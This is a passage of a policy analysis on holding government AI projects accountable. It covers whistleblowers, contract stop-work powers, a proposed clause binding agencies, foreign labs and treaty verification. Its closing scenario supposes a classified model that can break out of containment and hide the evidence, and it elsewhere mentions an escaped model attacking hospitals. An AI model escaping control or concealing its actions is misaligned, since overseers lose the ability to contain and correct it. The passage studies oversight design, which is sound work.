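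In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this law to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees on the Justice Department's advice, so Atkinson told them that a complaint existed. They received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. It reached them only because Atkinson was willing to confront his superiors, and Trump dismissed him the following April.

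A separate law protects contractors' employees elsewhere in government when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a danger could be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The government agency that protects federal whistleblowers has said it is "untested" whether existing law covers people who use internal dissent channels.

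Legal protection can also arrive too late. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer at the Hanford nuclear site, gave his managers a list of safety concerns about a plant for treating radioactive waste. His employer, a subcontractor, removed him from the project within days. The nuclear safety board investigated and found serious problems with the project's safety culture, and the company paid him $4.1 million in 2015. His warning reached a competent outside body, but the payment came years after he lost his job on the project, and other engineers will have noticed how he was treated.

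Civil servants' protection from dismissal is now in dispute. In March 2026 the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other "inferior officers" without restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The full Federal Circuit appeals court has agreed to review the decision. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported in October that Judge Jesse Furman had ruled against firings that rely on the president's constitutional powers to bypass civil service law.

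The outcome matters for any rule that lets staff stop a training run. In constitutional law, an officer is someone who holds significant government authority. An ordinary engineer is probably not one, but a federal employee with legal power to halt a national project might be, and that status could make the employee easier to fire.

### Safety terms in contracts

The Energy Department can hold the operators of most of its laboratories to account through their contracts. The standard terms let an official order work to stop if the contractor causes serious harm or an imminent danger to health, safety or the environment, and the contractor cannot claim extra money for the delay. The department can also reduce the contractor's fee.

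The department used the second power after a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground in 2014. It withheld about nine-tenths of the fee the laboratory's operator could have earned that year, and later decided not to extend the contract. A different company took over in 2018. The fee cut was arguably a better penalty than the settlement with New Mexico, because the company responsible paid for it rather than taxpayers.

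These terms were written for chemicals, radiation and machinery, so a contractor could dispute whether a dangerous test result counts as an imminent danger. A better contract would name the tests, the results that require a halt and the outside evaluators who may enter. In return for its data, the department could ask a partner such as Arcee for similar terms, including a right to delay the release of weights. Arcee could refuse, but it would lose the government's help.

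A contract gives the department power over a laboratory, but no one can use the contract to hold the department to account. If the energy secretary wants a model quickly, the official who manages the contract is unlikely to stop the work.

| Check | Can it see the model? | Can it stop the work? | Is it independent of the project's leader? | What if the leader ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | If it knows the model exists | Congress can cut off money, usually slowly | Yes | Subpoenas, hearings or lost funding |
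| Inspector general | Usually | No | Partly, since the president can dismiss most of the important ones | A letter to Congress |
| GAO | Sometimes | No | Yes | A report to Congress |
| Court | Rarely, if the model is secret | Yes, if someone can sue | Yes | Punishment for contempt |
| Freedom-of-information request | No, only records | No | Yes | A lawsuit |
| Whistleblower | Yes | No | No, the leader may control their job | A complaint to Congress |
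| Contract official | Yes | Yes | From the laboratory, but not from the department | A lost fee or contract |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the president could dismiss members | Depends on the law that creates it |

### A clause that covers agencies

Most of these bodies could do more if a law required government developers to test their models and stop when the results were bad. Congress could extend any of the pending AI bills to them with a clause along these lines:

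1. "Developer" includes any federal, state or local agency that trains a frontier model or directs someone else to train one, and any contractor that trains one for an agency. Revenue does not matter.
2. A government developer must obey this law to the same extent as a company, including its rules on permits, inspections, reports and fees.
3. The United States gives up its immunity from orders, lawsuits and fines under this law, including fines for violations that have ended.
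4. An agency pays its fines from its own budget. Its employees are not personally liable for them.
5. If information is classified, the developer sends it by the usual deadline to a review body whose members have clearances. Secrecy can limit publication, but it does not remove the duty to test, contain, report or admit inspectors.
6. The president may exempt one named model from one named duty for up to 90 days, and must give written reasons to the review body and Congress within two days. No exemption may cover containment.
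7. Nobody may spend public money on training or using a model while a stop order is in force.

The first item avoids the argument over the word "person", and the second avoids the dispute about permits in *Hancock v. Train*. The third follows the Federal Facility Compliance Act.

The fourth matters because the Treasury has a permanent fund for paying court judgments against the government. If that fund paid the fines, the agency would lose nothing. The sixth is meant to avoid routine renewals like those at Groom Lake. A president could renew a 90-day exemption too, but would have to explain it four times a year.

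A federal regulator would find it hard to enforce the law by suing another department, because the president is in charge of both and the Justice Department normally represents both. States do not have this problem, so Congress could let them enforce the rules for unclassified models, as it does for hazardous waste, and leave classified models to the review body.

The spending ban would work even if nobody sued. Federal officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available commit a crime. Prosecutors have apparently never brought such a case, but government lawyers and accountants take the rule seriously and might refuse to approve the payments.

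A president might argue that the clause interferes with the power to command the armed forces. That argument would be strongest against an outside body that tried to stop a model during a battle, and weaker against rules for training one. Congress has clear authority over money, so the seventh item would probably be the hardest to challenge.

### Foreign state laboratories

An American clause would do nothing about a state laboratory in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi, but other countries can put pressure on such a laboratory if it wants to sell to them. In 2020 the EU's aviation safety agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines, then state-owned, from flying to Europe after a minister said that about a third of the country's pilots had dubious licences. The agency lifted the ban in November 2024, once it was satisfied with Pakistan's safety oversight.

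The AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over models. This power should be effective against a laboratory that sells access to its model and wants European customers. It is less effective against models with open weights, and has no effect on a military model that never leaves the country that built it.

Governments could also test each other's models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has evaluated American commercial models, and CAISI has evaluated Chinese ones, but both tested models that outsiders could use. Testing a secret model would require its owner's cooperation. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to measure underground nuclear explosions so that they could verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests. The treaty took effect in 1990.

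A similar exchange for AI could start with containment. Each government could let the other's observers check whether a model stayed inside a test network, without revealing the model's weights or purpose. But the host could substitute a safer model, and the observers might not notice.

A treaty without inspections may restrain only the governments that intend to comply. The Soviet Union joined the treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors to visit the laboratory.

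AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear fuel in one respect. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, Hastings-Woodhouse explains, but a computation leaves no physical trace that shows whether a treaty allowed it. She therefore favours controls built into the chips. One proposal describes programmable devices that would block forbidden work, and its backers estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months. Putting them into enough chips to matter would take much longer. She would have an Energy Department laboratory such as Sandia do the research, outside the secret project, so that foreign scientists could take part.

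If a state laboratory's model causes damage abroad, international law offers a way to claim compensation. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, including those of a province or emirate, and for what private contractors do on its instructions. It must also take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries.

The Soviet Union once paid Canada for an accident involving a Soviet government satellite. In 1978 Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars towards the clean-up and accepted 3 million in 1981. But a treaty already made states liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, whether or not they were careless, and nobody doubted whose satellite it was. No such treaty exists for AI, and a country whose hospitals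 were attacked by an escaped model might never prove where the model came from. It might also have no court to go to, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

### A dangerous result that the director wants to ignore

Imagine the contractor at a nuclear weapons laboratory is training a classified model to find flaws in foreign networks. Halfway through the run, a test shows the model can break out of its containment and hide the evidence. The laboratory's own rules require staff to stop at this point. The director wants to continue because the White House expects a demonstration in a month.

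Under present American rules, the test team, the director and perhaps the department's programme managers know about the result. The laboratory wrote its own danger threshold, so it can change it. No public rule requires the director to report the result outside the department. The nuclear safety board has no clear authority over software unrelated to a nuclear facility, and CAISI tests a model only if someone asks.

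The department's contract official could order a halt if they learned of the result and decided it was an imminent danger. The energy secretary or the president could also stop the run, but they may be the people who want the demonstration. A court would probably never hear about the model.

The engineers are the remaining check. One of them could use the Energy Department's process for professional disagreements, though that might not delay anything, or call the inspector general. If the inspector general understood the problem and acted within a few days, a seven-day letter could reach Congress in the second week. Committee staff could then visit the laboratory and threaten its budget. Passing a law to cut off its funding would take longer than the month the director needs.

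| Time since the test | Present rules | Hastings-Woodhouse's design with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The team tells the director, and the run continues | An engineer stops the run through the duty officer and explains why to the audit and risk teams |
| First day | The director decides whether to tell the department | The board, the review body and a senior official receive the result |
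| First week | An engineer may call the inspector general | The board examines the safety case, and the run stays paused unless four of its five members vote to resume |
| Second week | Congress may receive a letter | Congress receives the board's decision and any request for an exemption |
| After a month | The run is finished, and the model is ready to demonstrate | The run is still paused unless the laboratory has shown that it can contain the model |

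The director could still defeat the proposed system by making sure nobody ran the test. Fixed testing dates and outside testers with security clearances would make that difficult, though the testers might not think of the right test either.

The director could also appeal to the president, who could dismiss the board members who voted no. The board would then lack the four votes needed for work to resume, and the spending ban would apply until the Senate confirmed new members. If the president ordered the laboratory to carry on anyway, an Energy Department official would have to commit a crime to pay for the work.
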